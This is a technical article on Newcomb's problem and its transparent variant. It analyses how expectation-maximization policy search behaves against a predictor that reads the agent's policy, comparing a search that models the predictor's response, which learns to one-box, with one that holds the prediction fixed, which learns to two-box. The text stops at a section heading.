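# Newcomb's problem and policy search that models how a predictor reads the policy

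## The predictor problems and the search method

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of rational choice. A person must choose between two options after a predictor has set the payoffs based on a forecast of that choice. The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. Philosophers have argued about the right choice ever since.

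The same puzzle arises in a calculable form for a planner that searches over its own policies. A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each situation. The planner adjusts some of the numbers in the rule to find the values that earn the most reward. If a predictor reads those numbers, changing them also changes the prediction, and the search method must either account for that effect or ignore it. On Newcomb's problem, this choice can determine which policy the planner ends up with.

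### The two problems

In the standard version of Newcomb's problem, a transparent box holds 1,000 dollars and an opaque box holds either 1,000,000 dollars or nothing. The participant may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). Beforehand, a predictor examined the participant and put the million in the opaque box if it predicted one-boxing, or left the box empty if it predicted two-boxing. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) treats two arguments as central. The argument for one-boxing is that people who take one box usually find the million, while people who take both usually leave with 1,000 dollars. The argument for two-boxing is that the participant can no longer change the contents, so taking both boxes yields 1,000 dollars more whatever the opaque box holds. Evidential decision theory, which rates an action by what one should expect on learning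 that one has performed it, recommends one-boxing. Causal decision theory, which rates an action by its effects, recommends two-boxing. Neal defends two-boxing in every scenario that someone could stage with present technology, but makes an exception for a nearly perfect predictor that simulates the participant's thoughts. Neal holds that even causal reasoning favours one-boxing in that case, because the participant might be the simulation, whose choice determines whether the predictor fills the box.

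In the transparent version, both boxes are see-through, so the participant knows before choosing whether the million is there. The predictor put it there if and only if it predicted that the participant, on seeing two full boxes, would leave the 1,000 dollars. Allan Gibbard and William Harper discussed transparent boxes in the late 1970s, and in 2006 Gary Drescher gave the version now in common use. Evidential and causal decision theory both recommend two-boxing here, because once the participant sees the million, leaving the 1,000 dollars neither affects whether it is there nor provides any new evidence about it. Defenders of one-boxing reply that people disposed to take both boxes will hardly ever see the million, and that anyone who knew the problem was coming would want to commit in advance to leaving the 1,000 dollars.

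Neither statement specifies exactly what the predictor predicts. In Neal's specification, it predicts the participant's choice correctly with some fixed probability, which is the same for those who take one box and those who take two. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) uses a policy-reading predictor, whose forecast depends on the action probabilities in the agent's policy. The two differ when the agent randomizes. If the agent chooses by flipping a fair coin, a predictor of actions has to foresee how the coin will land, while a policy-reading predictor needs only to know that the coin is fair, and fills the box half the time. Bell and colleagues think the policy-reading kind is more realistic for AI systems, since a program can at least act pseudo-randomly while its source code reveals the distribution it draws from. They add that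 no new theory is needed when the predictor forecasts actions with fixed accuracy and the agent cannot randomize unpredictably. A Markov decision process can represent that case. In this standard model of sequential choice, rewards and the next state depend only on the current state and action.

After 1969, Nozick returned to the problem in a 1974 essay and a 1993 book, as Schmidtz and Wright (2008) recount in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*.

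### Policies, payoffs and two standards for a policy

A planner can search over policies only if it can represent them as numbers. Furmston and Lever (2015), in *A Gauss-Newton Method for Markov Decision Processes*, describe policy search as making the policy a differentiable function of a parameter, then using local information, such as a gradient, to adjust the parameter in small steps until it reaches a local optimum. The standard Newcomb problem needs only one parameter, p, the probability of one-boxing. The transparent version needs two, the probability of one-boxing after seeing a full box and the probability after seeing an empty one, and the predictor consults only the first. Below, θ (theta) stands for a policy's parameters.

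Bell and colleagues model the predictor using a Newcomblike decision process. Like a Markov decision process, it has states, actions, a transition function, a bounded reward function and a discount factor that shrinks later rewards, but its transition and reward functions take the whole policy as an input along with the state and action. Their motivating example is a self-driving car. If a manufacturer tested careful and aggressive driving on randomly chosen days, other motorists would not know which style they were facing and would treat both the same. Once self-driving cars are common and known to be timid, motorists cut them off, and careful driving becomes slower than the test suggested. The reward for a careful manoeuvre then depends on how often the car is careful. The definition does not require the other drivers to respond rationally, so some of these processes do not fit easily into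 game theory.

Bell and colleagues mostly assume that the process is continuous, meaning that a small change in the policy changes rewards and transitions only slightly. They argue that even a predictor with the source code may be unable to extract exact action probabilities and would have to estimate them by sampling. Continuity also guarantees that a best policy exists, whereas there can be none when the predictor reacts abruptly.

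Their version of Newcomb's problem has one state, two actions and these payoffs:

| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxing | 10 | 0 |
| Two-boxing | 15 | 5 |

The box is full with probability p, the agent's own probability of one-boxing. One-boxing therefore earns 10p on average and two-boxing earns 5 + 10p, which is 5 more whatever p may be. Weighting each action by how often the policy takes it gives the expected reward of the policy as a whole:

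J(p) = p · 10p + (1 − p)(5 + 10p) = 5 + 5p

The payoff rises from 5 for a sure two-boxer to 10 for a sure one-boxer. The small prize is half the size of the large one, compared with a thousandth in Nozick's story. Both classic arguments still apply, and the numbers are easier to follow.

The policy with the highest expected reward, when the predictor's response to it counts, is the ex ante optimal policy. Here it is p = 1. A different standard asks whether a policy can stand up to scrutiny from the inside. A policy is ratifiable if every action it ever takes has the highest expected reward of all available actions, given that the agent follows that very policy. In symbols, writing v(a, π) for the expected reward of action a under policy π:

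if π(a) > 0, then v(a, π) ≥ v(b, π) for every action b

The definition makes sense only because the reward function assigns a value to actions that the policy never takes. A policy that always one-boxes (p = 1) earns 10, but the agent would get 15 if it took both boxes once while the predictor still read the policy as one-boxing. So p = 1 is not ratifiable, and neither is any mixture. The only ratifiable policy is p = 0, which earns half as much as p = 1.

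The name comes from ratificationism, the doctrine that a decision is rational only if the act it selects has the highest expected utility given that decision. Bell and colleagues treat the policy as the decision and the action drawn from it as the act. They report that philosophers still dispute whether rationality requires ratifiability. The condition matters either way for value-based learners, which estimate the reward of each action and prefer the one with the highest estimate, because under broad assumptions they can settle only on ratifiable policies.

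Bell and colleagues call the condition above strong ratifiability. Their weak version requires only that all the actions a policy takes have equal expected reward, so any policy that always takes the same action satisfies it, including always one-boxing. Even the weak version can exclude the best policy. In one of their examples, two actions incur the same large penalty, which grows as the policy moves away from an even mixture, and one action's reward is 1 higher than the other's. The best policy takes the better action with probability 101/200, so it mixes two actions with unequal expected rewards and is not even weakly ratifiable.

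### Planning by expectation-maximization

Expectation-maximization is a method for estimating parameters when part of the data is hidden. Peter Dayan and Geoffrey Hinton applied it to reinforcement learning in 1997, and Toussaint and Storkey (2006), in *Probabilistic Inference for Solving Discrete and Continuous State Markov Decision Processes*, extended it to planning without a fixed time limit. *An Expectation-Maximization Perspective on Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2025) derives the same expectation and maximization steps for training language models, with a chain of reasoning in place of a sequence of actions.

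The method first turns rewards into probabilities. Tottori and Kobayashi (2021), in *Forward and Backward Bellman Equations Improve the Efficiency of the EM Algorithm*, subtract the lowest possible reward from each reward and divide by the range, so that every reward lies between 0 and 1. They then treat the scaled reward as the probability of a yes-or-no event, which we can call success. In the table, the lowest reward is 0 and the highest is 15, so the probability of success is 2/3 for one-boxing with a full box, 1 for two-boxing with a full box, 1/3 for two-boxing with an empty box, and 0 for one-boxing with an empty box.

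Under this reading, the policy that makes success most probable also has the highest expected reward. Finding the parameters that make success most probable is a maximum likelihood problem. The calculation treats success as observed data, and the states and actions that led to it as hidden data.

Each round then has two steps. The E-step lists the possible histories and weights each by its probability under the current policy multiplied by its reward. Dividing the weights by their total gives the probability distribution over histories conditional on success. The M-step keeps those weights fixed and chooses new parameters that make the weighted histories as probable as possible. If the policy has a free probability for each action in each state, the M-step sets each probability to that action's share of the weight in that state.

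For example, a policy might choose between two levers, one that gives a prize with probability 0.8 and one that does so with probability 0.4, and start by pulling each half the time. The E-step gives the levers weights of 0.4 and 0.2, which scale to 2/3 and 1/3, and the M-step adopts these as the new policy. The better lever's share rises to 4/5 in the next round and 8/9 in the one after. Its odds double each round because it gives a prize twice as often as the other lever, and the policy's chance of a prize rises from 0.60 to 0.67, 0.72 and 0.76, approaching 0.8.

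Adding a constant to every reward changes how fast the policy moves, but multiplying every reward by a constant has no effect, since the constant drops out when the weights are scaled. If both levers in the example paid an extra 1 on every pull, the ratio of their average rewards would fall from 2 to about 1.29, and the policy would move much more slowly toward the same answer. The payoffs in the table don't need a constant added. An action with probability zero gets no weight and can never return, so a search has to start from a policy that uses every action.

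Why the expected reward never falls is easiest to see from a lower bound that Furmston and Barber (2012) set out in *Efficient Inference in Markov Control Problems*. Write h for a history, R(h) for its reward, P(h | θ) for its probability and q for any set of weights that sum to 1. Then

log J(θ) ≥ Σ q(h) log [ P(h | θ) R(h) / q(h) ]

because the logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms. The E-step picks the q that makes the two sides equal at the current parameters. The M-step raises the right-hand side. The left-hand side lies at or above it, so the expected reward at the new parameters cannot be lower than it was before. The argument needs P(h | θ) to include every way in which the parameters affect the history, a condition that ordinary planning problems meet without effort.

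Toussaint and Storkey made this work for processes without a fixed end. They replace the endless process with a mixture of finite ones, each of which gives a reward only at its last step, and assign a process of length T the probability (1 − γ)γᵀ, where γ is the discount factor. The probability of success in the mixture is then exactly (1 − γ) times the expected discounted reward, so maximizing one maximizes the other. On a maze of 100 by 100 cells in which actions had a 0.2 chance of leading to a random move, their planner produced the same policies as the classical methods of value iteration and policy iteration in all the states it was at all likely to visit.

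That experiment used a shortcut, the greedy M-step, which gives probability 1 to the action with the highest chance of success under the current policy instead of giving each action its share of the weight. Toussaint and Storkey show that with exact calculation this makes the method equivalent to policy iteration, and in a Markov decision process it reaches the optimum sooner. The shortcut is not justified with a policy-reading predictor, because changing the policy also changes the chance of success after each action. Applied to the payoffs in the table, it would choose two-boxing in the first round, because two-boxing is worth 5 more at every p. The calculations in the following sections on Newcomb's problem use the gradual M-step.

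Here the policy is a parameter that the method adjusts, while actions are hidden events that it averages over. Much of the related literature separates parameters from hidden events differently. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes control as inference, which attaches a yes-or-no optimality variable to every time step and infers which actions are probable given that the variable is yes. The common form of this approach uses exponentials of the reward as weights and produces a policy that keeps some randomness by design. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a broad overview of the field, presents a form of expectation-maximization with similar exponential weights, in which a temperature controls how sharply the E-step favours high returns.

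Tolpin (2026), in *MDP Planning as Policy Inference*, treats the policy as the unknown to be inferred. Each deterministic policy gets a weight equal to the exponential of its expected return, and the agent acts by drawing a policy from the resulting distribution. With the two levers, expectation-maximization ends by always pulling the better one, while Tolpin's formula pulls it with probability 0.599. Tolpin's version of control as inference, which takes the exponential of each actual payout before averaging, pulls it with probability 0.585.

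A model that treats the policy as an unknown can include a predictor. If the predictor reads whichever deterministic policy the agent has drawn, the one-boxing policy returns 10 and the two-boxing policy returns 5. Applying Tolpin's weighting to these payoffs gives one-boxing a probability of about 0.993. Dividing the rewards by 15 first lowers that to 0.583, because in Tolpin's account the size of a reward represents how strongly the agent prefers it. Expectation-maximization gives the same result after that rescaling, and it produces a single policy for the predictor to read. Both properties make it more convenient for comparing cases where the prediction changes with the policy to cases where it does not.

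### The prediction as a hidden variable

In a Markov decision process, the logarithm of a history's probability is the sum of terms for the starting state, the transitions and the actions. Only the action terms contain the policy parameters, so the M-step in Toussaint and Storkey's method, and in Furmston and Barber's, reduces to fitting the policy to the reward-weighted actions. A predictor that reads the policy adds another term containing the parameters.

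Let m be the prediction, which takes the value full or empty according to what the predictor does with the box, and let f(m | θ) be its probability when the policy has parameters θ. For Bell and colleagues' predictor, f(full | p) = p. Once θ is fixed, the prediction and the action are independent, since the predictor knows the probabilities but not the draw. The probability that a single trial has prediction m and action a and ends in success is

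P(m, a, success | θ) = f(m | θ) · π(a | θ) · r(m, a)

where r is the scaled reward. The E-step works out the weights q(m, a) by evaluating this product at the current parameters θ₀ for all four combinations of prediction and action and dividing by their sum. The M-step then has to choose θ so as to maximize

Q(θ, θ₀) = Σ q(m, a) [ log π(a | θ) + log f(m | θ) ]

plus a constant that does not involve θ.

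Full search maximizes this whole expression. Frozen search drops log f and maximizes only the part with log π. Both use the same E-step and recompute the prediction from the new policy at the start of the next round, so frozen search never uses a prediction more than one round old. It omits only how the prediction would respond to the policy change being considered.

Leaving log f in place amounts to differentiating through the predictor. Expected reward is the sum over histories of P(h | θ) R(h), and the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm. Dividing by J(θ) therefore gives

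∇ log J(θ) = Σ q(m, a) [ ∇ log π(a | θ) + ∇ log f(m | θ) ]

with q evaluated at the same θ. The right-hand side is also the gradient of Q with respect to its first argument at θ = θ₀. For ordinary decision processes the identity is familiar. Furmston and Barber give it for the logarithm of expected reward, and their companion paper of 2012, *A Unifying Perspective of Parametric Policy Search Methods for Markov Decision Processes*, states it for expected reward itself. The step to predictor problems consists in letting the environment's probabilities depend on θ too, and the derivation goes through unchanged. The extra part, the one with log f, is the predictor term.

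The table's payoffs give a quick check at p = 1/2. All four combinations of prediction and action have probability 1/4, and the E-step produces these weights:

| Prediction and action | Reward | E-step weight |
|---|---|---|
| Full, one-boxing | 10 | 1/3 |
| Full, two-boxing | 15 | 1/2 |
| Empty, one-boxing | 0 | 0 |
| Empty, two-boxing | 5 | 1/6 |

One-boxing has one third of the weight and two-boxing has two thirds, so the action term of the gradient is (1/3)/(1/2) − (2/3)/(1/2) = −2/3. The full box has five sixths of the weight and the empty box has one sixth, so the predictor term is (5/6)/(1/2) − (1/6)/(1/2) = +4/3. The two terms sum to +2/3. This matches the direct calculation, since J(p) = 5 + 5p has slope 5 and value 7.5 at this point, and 5/7.5 = 2/3. Frozen search uses only the action term, −2/3, so it lowers p.

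The identity generally holds only at the current parameters. An M-step usually moves away from them, and Q and log J diverge as it does. Furmston and Barber prove in a companion paper that, for ordinary decision processes, the step agrees to first order with an approximate form of Newton's method, so expectation-maximization and gradient ascent both start uphill but take different steps. For full search, the lower bound still guarantees that no round reduces expected reward, because P(h | θ) includes the predictor. Frozen search has no such guarantee, because it improves the policy against a prediction that will have changed by the time the policy takes effect.

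Frozen search is closely tied to ratifiability. Up to a positive factor, the action part of the gradient for p is the expected reward of one-boxing minus that of two-boxing under the current policy. For p strictly between 0 and 1, this part is zero only if the two actions have the same expected reward, which is exactly when a mixture of them is ratifiable. Within the same range, full search rests where the slope of expected reward with respect to p is zero. The two searches therefore have different resting conditions whenever the predictor term is not zero, even when run on the same model from the same starting point.

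In ordinary planning, it is a mistake to omit a real dependence on the parameters. Tottori and Kobayashi criticize an earlier algorithm for teams of agents for overlooking such a dependence, which they say means it may miss the optimal policy in general. A causal decision theorist could answer that dropping the predictor term in Newcomb's problem is different, because the boxes are already filled when the participant deliberates, so holding their contents fixed is accurate. Neal observes that the problem separates the two decision theories only if the participant has time to think after the boxes are set, because earlier thinking might causally affect the prediction. The two positions are therefore partly compatible, since full search computes the best policy to have when the predictor looks, and a two-boxer can agree with the answer. They disagree about whether an agent that deliberates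 after the boxes are filled still has reason to follow that policy.

There appears to be no published run of expectation-maximization on Newcomb's problem. The calculations in the coming sections are derivations that a reader can check by hand, not experimental results. They use Bell and colleagues' payoffs or payoffs stated with the calculation. The nearest published experiment is in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026), which tests agents designed to do well in the worst case among a set of possible environments. Its predictor reads the agent's probability p of one-boxing and, at accuracy α, predicts one-boxing with probability (2α − 1)p + (1 − α). At perfect accuracy this is p, as in Bell and colleagues' version. The agent, which had a world model made for Newcomb-like problems, consistently chose the policy with the highest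 expected reward, which meant one-boxing against all but nearly random predictors. This is closer to full search than to frozen search, though the algorithm is different.

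## Newcomb's problem when the search includes the predictor's response

Full search, which lets the prediction change along with the policy, learns to one-box in Newcomb's problem. With the payoffs of Bell and colleagues, if the probability of one-boxing, p, starts strictly between 0 and 1, it rises in every round and approaches 1. The same update results if the policy acts twice, once inside the predictor and once in front of the boxes. Several authors have used this two-action model to argue that even a causal decision theorist should one-box.

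### The two parts of the slope

The expected reward J(p) = 5 + 5p hides two opposing effects. To separate them, let a be the probability that the agent one-boxes and f the probability that the opaque box is full. The opaque box adds 10 whenever it is full, whatever the agent does, and the sure prize adds 5 whenever the agent takes both boxes:

J(a, f) = 10f + 5(1 − a)

Raising a alone changes the expected reward at a rate of −5, because the agent gives up the sure prize more often. Raising f alone changes it at a rate of +10. A predictor that reads the policy sets f = p, and the agent acts with a = p, so raising p raises both, and the expected reward changes at a rate of −5 + 10 = +5. The −5 reflects the classic argument for two-boxing, and the +10 is the predictor term.

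With the usual amounts of 1,000,000 and 1,000 dollars, the action part is −1,000 and the predictor term is +1,000,000, so the total slope is +999,000. In general, the slope is the large prize minus the sure prize. Full search therefore favours one-boxing against a predictor that reads p exactly whenever the opaque box can hold more than the transparent one. The predictor term would be smaller for a less accurate predictor.

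### The full update

The E-step weights each combination of prediction and action by its probability times its reward:

| Prediction and action | Probability | Reward | Weight before scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full, one-boxing | p² | 10 | 10p² |
| Full, two-boxing | p(1 − p) | 15 | 15p(1 − p) |
| Empty, one-boxing | (1 − p)p | 0 | 0 |
| Empty, two-boxing | (1 − p)² | 5 | 5(1 − p)² |

The weights add up to 5 + 5p, the expected reward. Dividing by this total gives the two quantities that the M-step needs. A is the share of the weight on one-boxing and B is the share on a full box:

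A = 10p² / (5 + 5p) = 2p² / (1 + p)

B = [10p² + 15p(1 − p)] / (5 + 5p) = p(3 − p) / (1 + p)

The M-step chooses the new p to maximize

(A + B) log p + (2 − A − B) log(1 − p)

A statistician would maximize the same expression to estimate the bias of a coin from two tosses, if A and B were the fractions of a head seen on each toss. The best estimate is the average:

new p = (A + B) / 2 = p(p + 3) / [2(1 + p)]

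Starting from an even mixture, the first rounds go as follows:

| Round | p | One-boxing share A | Full-box share B | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.500 | 0.333 | 0.833 | 7.50 |
| 1 | 0.583 | 0.430 | 0.890 | 7.92 |
| 2 | 0.660 | 0.525 | 0.930 | 8.30 |
| 3 | 0.728 | 0.613 | 0.957 | 8.64 |

After ten rounds, p is 0.956 and the expected reward is 9.78. A is below p in every row because two-boxing earns more than one-boxing for any given prediction, which makes success evidence that the agent took both boxes. B is above p by a larger margin because success is stronger evidence that the box was full, so the average of A and B is higher than the old p.

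Subtracting the old p from the new one gives the size of the step:

new p − p = p(1 − p) / [2(1 + p)]

This is positive for p strictly between 0 and 1 and zero at both ends, so the search leaves p unchanged only at p = 0 and p = 1. Near 1, each round shrinks the remaining gap to about three quarters of its size, so p converges to 1. Near 0, each round multiplies p by about 1.5, so p moves away from 0. A policy that starts by one-boxing 1% of the time passes 50% in the twelfth round.

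A search that starts at exactly p = 0 never moves, because one-boxing then gets no weight. Plain gradient ascent on p would leave 0 immediately, because the slope of the expected reward there is +5. The step above equals p(1 − p)/2 times the slope of log J, so it is zero at p = 0 and p = 1 whatever the slope.

With the traditional dollar amounts, the search moves faster. Starting from 0.5, p rises to 0.750, 0.875 and 0.937, roughly halving its distance to 1 in each round. Near 0, each round multiplies p by about 500. The sure prize slows the search because it rewards two-boxing even when the other box is empty, but 1,000 dollars has almost no effect beside a million.

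### The predictor as a second use of the policy

The M-step averages two shares because the parameter p appears twice in the probability of a history, once in the prediction and once in the action. Parameters also repeat in ordinary planning problems whenever an agent acts more than once under one rule. In Furmston and Barber's version of the M-step, the new probability of an action in a state is proportional to its reward-weighted frequency, summed over all the time steps at which the agent might take it.

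Newcomb's problem can therefore be rewritten as a planning problem with two time steps and no predictor that reads the policy. At the first step, the agent draws an action from its policy inside the predictor, which fills the box if the action is one-boxing. At the second step, the agent draws again, independently, and collects the reward. It has to use the same probability p of one-boxing at both steps because it can't tell which step it is at.

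Planning when an agent cannot tell all its situations apart is a standard problem, and Toussaint, Harmeling and Storkey (2006), in *Probabilistic inference for solving (PO)MDPs*, derived the expectation-maximization update for it. Their M-step multiplies an action's old probability by the action's value, summed over the states the agent might be in and weighted by how often the policy visits each one. Applied to the two-step problem, the update needs these values:

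| Use of the policy | Value of one-boxing | Value of two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the predictor | 15 − 5p | 5 − 5p |
| In front of the boxes | 10p | 5 + 10p |
| Sum | 15 + 5p | 10 + 5p |

The first row gives the real agent's average earnings when the draw inside the predictor fills the box and when it leaves the box empty. Multiplying the sums by p and 1 − p and scaling the products to add up to 1 gives p(p + 3) / [2(1 + p)] again. Full search on Newcomb's problem is therefore ordinary planning for an agent that acts twice and cannot tell the two occasions apart. Leaving out the first row gives the update with the prediction held fixed, which the next section works through.

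The rewriting also inherits a weakness that Toussaint and colleagues point out: expectation-maximization guarantees only a local optimum. For problems with hidden states, they knew of no efficient greedy shortcut that didn't immediately get stuck in a poor solution. The expected reward in Newcomb's problem is a straight line, so it has no poor local optima, but other predictor problems do.

### Causal reasoning about which use one is

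An agent that knows its policy runs in two places can ask which one it is in. Taylor (2016), in *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy*, proved the general result stated in the title, which applies to agents in this position. UDT, or updateless decision theory, here means computing the policy with the highest expected reward in advance and following it. CDT is causal decision theory. SIA, the self-indication assumption, is a rule for beliefs about one's own location. It makes the probability of being in a state proportional to the number of times the agent expects to visit that state. In a memoryless environment, the agent chooses based only on its current observation.

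Taylor calls a policy locally optimal if every action it ever takes after an observation has the highest expected reward. This expectation accounts for the agent's uncertainty about which state it is in and assumes that the agent follows the same policy everywhere else. The theorem is that every ex ante optimal policy is locally optimal. The proof involves shifting a little probability from one action to another after some observation. This changes the expected reward in proportion to the difference between the two actions' values, averaged over the states with that observation and weighted by expected visits. If a policy used an inferior action, shifting some probability to a better one would raise the expected reward, so the policy could not have been ex ante optimal.

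In the two-step version of Newcomb's problem, each use of the policy occurs exactly once in every history, so the agent gives each use probability one half. Halving the sums in the table gives 7.5 + 2.5p for one-boxing and 5 + 2.5p for two-boxing. One-boxing is better by 2.5 at every p, so the only locally optimal policy is p = 1, always one-boxing. Expectation-maximization gets stuck at always two-boxing, even though that policy is not locally optimal.

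This reverses the result of the previous section, where p = 0 was the only ratifiable policy. Both tests compare actions causally while holding the rest of the policy fixed. The difference is that Bell and colleagues' agent is certain that it is in front of the boxes, while Taylor's agent allows that it may be the draw that determines their contents.

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) make the same argument with the traditional prizes in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* If the agent is the predictor's simulation, one-boxing gains 1,000,000 dollars, and if it is the real agent, one-boxing loses 1,000. With probability one half on each, one-boxing gains 499,500 dollars in expectation. This is half of the 999,000 slope found above, because the slope adds the effects of both uses while the agent's expectation averages them.

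How to assign such probabilities is controversial in general. If a coin toss decided whether the predictor ran a simulation at all, a "thirder" would put the chance of being the simulation at one third, and a "halfer" would say one quarter. Taylor uses the thirder's rule. The two camps agree on the basic Newcomb problem, where the simulation always runs.

Evidential decision theory reaches the same policy through different reasoning, as Caspar Oesterheld explained in a comment under Taylor's post. An evidential reasoner treats its choice as settling what every copy with the same observation does, so in Newcomb's problem it values one-boxing at 10 and two-boxing at 5, whichever copy it is. One-boxing therefore has an advantage of 5, compared with 2.5 for a causal reasoner that changes one use of the policy at a time.

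### When a policy passes the test without being best

Changing one use of the policy at a time is harmless in Newcomb's problem because the reward is a sum of separate parts, 10f for the prediction and 5(1 − a) for the action. The benefit of one-boxing in one place therefore does not depend on the policy's choice in the other. In problems where it does, a bad policy can pass Taylor's test. Taylor compares this to cooperative games, in which players can be stuck at a poor outcome that none of them can improve alone.

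Cooper and colleagues give an example with twin sisters, Dorothea and Theodora, in a prisoner's dilemma. Dorothea decides once whether to cooperate. Theodora wakes and decides twice, and the second time she does not remember the first. She counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Dorothea receives 3 if both cooperate, 5 if only Theodora does, 2 if neither does and 0 if only Dorothea does. On each awakening, Theodora behaves as if she drew three actions from Dorothea's policy, then followed the majority with probability 5/6 and went against it with probability 1/6. Dorothea's policy therefore has seven uses, six in Theodora's decisions and one in Dorothea's own.

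Three policies pass the causal test. They cooperate with probability 0, about 0.36 and about 0.88, and their expected rewards are 2.08, 1.68 and 2.19 respectively. The third is the ex ante optimum, and the second is the worst policy available. Never cooperating passes because the other two draws would outvote a single cooperative one, so Dorothea cannot influence Theodora by deviating once.

Full search handles this problem less well than Newcomb's. When the search counts all seven uses, each step equals p(1 − p)/7 times the slope of log J, where p is now the probability of cooperating. A search that starts above about p = 0.36 ends at 0.88, while one that starts below it falls to 0. The search stays at the worst policy only if it starts exactly there. Causal reasoning lacks this protection because it requires only that no single deviation from a policy look better.

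### How far the reconciliation extends

Taylor's theorem requires the predictor to contain a copy of the agent that can be modeled as another place where the policy acts. Taylor acknowledges that translating a decision problem into this form involves assumptions, and leaves open how to treat cases where the agent simulates the predictor. A predictor that reads the policy needs no copy, because it can get p from the source code. This difference doesn't change the calculation for Newcomb's problem, because a predictor that reads p and then randomizes fills the box exactly as often as one that draws a single action from the policy.

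For other predictors the substitution may be impossible. Cooper and colleagues prove that a finite number of independent draws can reproduce a predictor's response only if the response is a polynomial in the action probabilities that can be written without negative coefficients. Suppose a predictor fills the box with probability 4p(1 − p), where p is the agent's probability of one-boxing. It always fills the box for an agent that chooses by a fair coin, and never for an agent certain to two-box. To match the second case, a simulating predictor would have to leave the box empty whenever all its draws came out as two-boxing. With a fair coin, any finite number of draws can come out that way, so the simulating predictor could not fill the box every time.

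Their more general method requires only that the predictor's response be differentiable, not that the predictor actually run a simulation. It gives the agent a probability of "being" each part of the environment, which increases with how strongly that part responds to small changes in the policy. Under this rule, a policy passes the causal test exactly when no small shift toward any action would increase expected reward, so every ex ante optimal policy passes. The result is mathematically clean, but the probabilities it relies on are harder to defend as beliefs. An agent may have good reason to suspect that it is a simulation, but much less reason to think it might be a predictor that has merely read its code. Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent should perhaps identify with anything certain to act exactly as it does, though a causal decision theorist need not accept that.

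It also doesn't work for the agent to imagine itself as the predictor and apply the predictor's whole response rule to its own choice. Cooper and colleagues tried this on a problem with two boxes and a predictor that draws four actions from the policy. The best policy favours one box over the other, but no policy with such a preference passes the test under these beliefs.

Two further conditions are essential. One is that the predictor's response must be continuous. If it can jump suddenly, some problems have only one optimal policy, and that policy fails the causal test under any reasonable beliefs about location. Beliefs are reasonable here if they take seriously the possibility of being an exact copy and give no weight to situations that cannot arise.

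The copies must also randomize independently. In Cooper and colleagues' example, an agent may pay 1 dollar to open one of two boxes. There are 3 dollars in whichever box a simulation of the agent did not choose, or in a random box if it chose neither. If the agent and the simulation randomize independently, choosing a box by a fair coin earns 50 cents on average. If their choices always match, any box the agent opens is empty, so the best policy is to decline. But an agent that expects its simulation to decline also expects the 3 dollars to be in a random box, so by causal reasoning it should pay to open one. A search that models the matching choices can still find that declining has the highest expected reward, but causal reasoning does not justify that policy.

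The agent's evidence about its location also matters. Cooper and colleagues mention twins in a prisoner's dilemma who wear differently coloured shoes. Each can tell which twin she is by looking down, so ordinary uncertainty about location gives her no reason to cooperate, even though their choices are still linked. The same difficulty would arise in Newcomb's problem if the predictor's simulation differed from reality in some detail the agent could see.

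Ex ante optimality in these theorems counts everything the policy is evidence for, including effects that no commitment could cause. If the predictor based its forecast on the agent's DNA at birth, one-boxing would still have the highest expected reward by this standard. Cooper and colleagues note that a causal decision theorist planning at any time after birth would two-box, unless the agent thought it might itself be part of the prediction. Full search uses the same standard as the theorems, since it follows the dependence of f on p however that dependence arose.

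## Newcomb's problem when the prediction is held fixed during each update

Frozen search learns to two-box. It uses the same payoffs and E-step as full search but leaves the prediction out of the M-step. It ends at p = 0, where the expected reward is 5 instead of 10. A standard planning program would do this by default, because the usual M-step, such as Furmston and Barber's, fits only the actions.

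### The frozen update

As before, the E-step gives one-boxing the share A = 2p² / (1 + p) of the weight. Without the predictor's factor, the M-step chooses the new p to maximize

A log p + (1 − A) log(1 − p)

This is the coin problem from the previous section with one toss instead of two, so the best estimate is A itself:

new p = 2p² / (1 + p)

Starting from an even mixture, p collapses within a few rounds:

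| Round | p | Odds of one-boxing | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.500 | 1 | 7.50 |
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.5 | 6.67 |
| 2 | 0.167 | 0.2 | 5.83 |
| 3 | 0.048 | 0.05 | 5.24 |
| 4 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 5.02 |

Each round multiplies p by 2p / (1 + p), which is less than 1 when p is less than 1. So p falls in every round, and so does the expected reward, 5 + 5p.

In full search, the full box's larger share of the weight outweighs this decline. Frozen search leaves that share out.

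### Why every start leads to two-boxing

Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2021), in *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum*, study the same kind of update in ordinary decision processes. They show that when the policy has a free probability for each action, the new probability of an action is its old probability times its expected return, divided by the policy's average return. Frozen search follows this formula, with the returns calculated under the current prediction. Dividing the formula for one-boxing by the formula for two-boxing removes the average:

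new odds = old odds × v(one-boxing) / v(two-boxing)

The odds are p / (1 − p), and v is an action's expected reward under the current prediction. With the payoffs in the table from Bell and colleagues, the ratio is 10p / (5 + 10p). It starts at 0.5, then falls to 0.4 and 0.25, which explains the odds listed above.

The general result takes only a little more work. Let L be the large prize, S the sure prize and f the current probability that the opaque box is full. One-boxing earns Lf on average and two-boxing earns Lf + S, so each round multiplies the odds by

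Lf / (Lf + S)

This ratio grows with f, and f cannot exceed 1, so the ratio is at most L / (L + S). After n rounds, the odds are at most [L / (L + S)]ⁿ times their starting value. That bound shrinks to zero, so p does too. The proof requires a positive sure prize and a starting p below 1. It doesn't use the predictor's rule, so frozen search ends in two-boxing against any predictor, however accurate.

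A search that starts at exactly p = 1 stays there, because the update can't increase a two-boxing probability of zero. Štrupl and colleagues note that their update maps every deterministic policy to itself. But p = 1 is unstable, because each round multiplies a small probability of two-boxing by about 1.5. A policy that starts by one-boxing 99% of the time falls to 89% after six rounds, below 50% in the eleventh and below 1% in the fourteenth. Full search has the opposite pattern. Frozen search ends at p = 0, which is also the only ratifiable policy.

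### The step of the proof that fails

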